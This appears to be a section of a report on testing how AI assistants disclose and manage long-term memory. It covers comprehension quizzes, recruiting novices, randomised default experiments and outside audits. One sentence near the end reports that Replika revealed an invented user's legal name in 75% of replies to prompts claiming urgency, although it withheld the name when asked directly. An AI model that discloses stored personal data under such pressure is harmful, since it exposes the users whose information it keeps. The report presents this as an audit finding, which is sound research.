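A participant passes by getting all three essential questions right. Someone who gets one of these wrong may agree to a record they would otherwise have refused, or be unable to delete it. Mistakes on the fourth and fifth questions mostly make people too cautious, so they lose some convenience. The last question matters mainly for people who agreed. If they thought they would lose the recipes by refusing, their consent was not voluntary, and the company should count those cases separately.

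Ma and colleagues required at least five right answers out of six and stressed that this was a working criterion for the study, with no legal standing. Under that rule, someone who missed only the recipe question about whether the note is kept after the chat ends would still pass. Requiring correct answers to all three essential questions avoids this, and someone guessing among three options on each would pass about one time in 27.

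The company also has to decide how many people must pass before it releases the notice. For health notes, a reasonable minimum is 90% of the novices who tap "Yes". One in ten notes would still rest on a misunderstanding at that level, which is hard to call good, but it leaves room for careless answers. People who misunderstand and refuse don't count against the notice, since the assistant saves nothing about them. The company should set the minimum before it sees any results, and test enough people for the results to be reliable. If 90 out of 100 pass, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%.

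Researchers disagree about whether people should be able to see the text while they answer questions about it. *Fighting the Fog* (2021) put the questions on the same page as the excerpts from privacy policies, to test understanding rather than memory. Ma and colleagues took the policy away before people answered. An assistant company should test users both with and without the notice in view. If users answer wrongly with the notice on the screen, the wording has failed. But they also need to remember the main consequences later, such as when a relative asks to borrow the laptop.

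Regulators encourage such tests but do not require them. The Article 29 Working Party says an average member of the intended audience should be able to understand the information. It suggests that companies unsure whether theirs meets this standard could use user panels or readability tests, and could try out different formats before release. A readability test alone would miss wording that is easy to read but misleading, such as "Let me remember what matters to you."

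### Finding novices and testing them again

The easiest people for a company to recruit are its regular users and members of online survey panels, who are used to reading screens carefully. A novice user here is someone who lacks a working understanding of what the assistant keeps. This can include people who use it every day, or an AI researcher like the one Zhang and colleagues interviewed.

Researchers should select participants by what they already know about AI assistants. A screening question could be: "You tell an AI assistant today that you're vegetarian. Next month you ask for dinner ideas in a new chat. Could it take this into account?" Researchers should mix it with questions about other products so that it doesn't reveal the subject of the study. They should include both people who have hardly used an assistant and regular users who get the question wrong, and report results for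 each group separately.

A sample full of graduates would probably make a notice look clearer than it is, so it also helps to recruit through libraries, adult-education classes and telephone calls. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 11.8% of parents with a high-school education passed at the first attempt, compared with 32.1% of those with graduate degrees, though the study was too small to compare these groups firmly.

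If a test selects people because they answered wrongly, some of them will do better next time without any help, because they were merely careless or unlucky. The test therefore needs a control group that answers the same questions without seeing the notice.

A first session can't show how well a disclosure works once people are used to seeing it, or whether the stored record will surprise them, because nothing has been stored yet. The company should test the same people again after four to six weeks of ordinary use. If a fifth of them are likely to drop out, it should start with 204 people in each group to finish with 163. People may also have learned about the assistant's memory from the questions in the first session, so another group should use the product for the same period and answer questions only at the end.

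The company can keep testing the disclosure after release. The *COVI White Paper* (2020), which proposed a Covid contact-tracing app, included a plan to quiz a random sample of users and revise the app's explanations based on the results. Asking one user in a thousand a few voluntary questions would burden users much less than quizzing everyone.

### Testing the default

None of these measures shows how many people want memory. A company can learn something about this by randomly assigning new users different defaults. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) explains how to interpret the results when people's choices depend on the default.

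Suppose a company randomly assigns users to start with memory on or off. In the first group, 10% turn it off, and in the second, 25% turn it on. Because the assignment was random, both figures should hold for users in general. So about 25% would have memory under either default, 10% would do without it under either, and the remaining 65% follow the default.

Only the 35% who choose the same way under both defaults have revealed a preference. If y₁ is the share with memory when it starts on and y₀ the share when it starts off, the proportion of these consistent users who want memory is

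y₀ / (y₀ + 1 − y₁) = 0.25 / 0.35 ≈ 71%

This calculation depends on four assumptions:

1. **The default doesn't change what people want.** This could fail if users read "on" as advice and come to want memory because the company appears to recommend it.
2. **The company assigns the defaults at random.** Comparing Europeans who start with memory off with Americans who start with it on would mix up the effect of the default with differences between the two groups.
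3. **People who choose the same way under both defaults get what they want.** This fails if a false belief leads to the same mistake each time. Someone who thinks that memory lasts for one chat may have it on under either default and regret it.
4. **The default only pulls people towards itself.** Some users might reject whatever the company has chosen because they distrust it. With such users in the sample, 71% becomes a minimum.

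Novice users make the third assumption especially doubtful, so the company should run the comprehension test on the same people.

Even if all four assumptions hold, the 35% may not resemble the other 65%. People are more likely to change a setting when they feel strongly about it or know it exists, and either could be more common among people who want memory or among those who don't. Without further assumptions, the share of all users who want memory could be anywhere from 25% to 90%.

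Goldin and Reck used data from the company in Madrian and Shea's pension study to estimate how many employees wanted to be in the plan. At that company, 49.1% of employees joined when they had to sign up, and 85.9% were in the plan when enrolment was automatic. Of the 63.2% whose choice didn't depend on the default, 77.7% wanted to be in the plan. For the rest, the estimate was 70.9% after adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, but 56.1% in a model where people with more at stake are more likely to make an active choice.

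The company can learn more about the people who follow the default by making a second random change. Suppose it also gives half of each group, chosen at random, a one-tap switch on the first screen. Among users with the switch, 70% have memory when it starts on and 30% when it starts off. This means 60% choose consistently, 25 percentage points more than without the switch. The share who turn memory on when it starts off is only 5 points higher, so just one in five of the users who choose for themselves because of the switch wants memory, far below the earlier figure of 71%.

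This works only if the switch makes choosing easier without changing what people want, so the company shouldn't put a sales pitch for memory beside it. In the EU, the assistant also can't save health notes for the group that starts with memory on.

### Which repair for which failure

| Result | Likely problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Few people notice | Position, or too many routine notices | Move the notice near the message box and drop the trivial ones |
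| People notice but predict the consequences wrongly | Wording | Show the exact note with an example of its use |
| People understand but can't remove a note | Controls | Shorten the route and make "forget that" work in the chat |
| People pass at first but the record surprises them weeks later | Inferences, or a change to the product | Ask before using inferences, and save less |
| Most people follow the default, whichever it is | The setting doesn't reflect a decision | Ask everyone once, if they understand the question |

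A company should start at the top of the table, because people who never saw a notice can't show whether its wording works. It should also look at the results for each comprehension question separately. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 78.2% of parents answered the easiest question correctly and 32.4% answered the hardest correctly. Of those who got the hardest question wrong and then reviewed the material, 68.5% got it wrong again.

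If users still believe something false after that much explanation, changing the product may be easier than correcting the belief. For example, if most users think that deleting a chat also deletes the notes taken from it, the company could make the product delete both.

More explanation also places a greater burden on readers. About 17% of parents who saw the plain policy called the process a burden, compared with 44% of those who had to go through timed sections with explanations and retake the quiz if they failed. A company can reasonably ask test participants for that much effort, but it shouldn't require users to pass a quiz before they can save information such as a nut allergy.

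### What outsiders can check

Researchers and consumer groups can run the noticing, comprehension and ability tests on real products with only participants and ordinary accounts. In the ability test, however, they can't confirm that a note has left the company's storage. The surprise test is harder because they can show people only the part of the record that the company reveals.

Donated exports, like those Dash and colleagues used, show what an assistant wrote about real people, but not whether a user saw a notice or understood it. The donors in that study were regular users, so their exports tell us little about beginners. Garimella can't share the donated data for privacy reasons, but has made the analysis code available so that others can repeat the work on new exports.

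With scripted accounts, researchers know exactly what they told the assistant, so they can count how many saves came with a notice and test whether deletion works. Garimella suggests giving accounts different memories, asking them all the same questions and comparing the answers. This could reveal a memory's influence on an answer when the product's list of sources leaves it out.

The method takes a lot of work. Jarin and colleagues ran about 3,800 sessions over roughly 400 hours, and had to operate the websites through an automated browser because the companies' APIs don't include long-term memory. They dropped Grok because it blocked automated use, and Mistral's assistant because free accounts allowed only about 25 messages a day. Meta AI and Perplexity removed their memory features during the study.

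Tests with a scripted account can prove that an assistant still has a fact about the user, but a negative answer is only weak evidence that it has deleted the fact. Replika never gave the invented user's legal name when the researchers asked for it directly, but gave it in 75% of replies to prompts that claimed to be urgent.

Outsiders can't randomise a default, but companies sometimes create something close to an experiment. Under Anthropic's rule, for example, memory is on by default in most workplace organisations created from October 31, 2026. Researchers could survey members of organisations created just before and just after that date, much as the pension studies compared employees hired under different rules. They would have to survey each organisation the same length of time after its creation and check that the two groups were otherwise alike.

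Only the company can count how many users saw each notice, produce the complete profile or show what remains in storage after a deletion, but regulators can demand this evidence. The EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026) announced that 25 data-protection authorities would examine compliance with the GDPR's transparency duties that year. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to demonstrate that it is transparent, and the Article 29 Working Party advises keeping records of user tests as evidence. A regulator could ask for the test questions, the pass mark and the results for every version tested, including those that failed.
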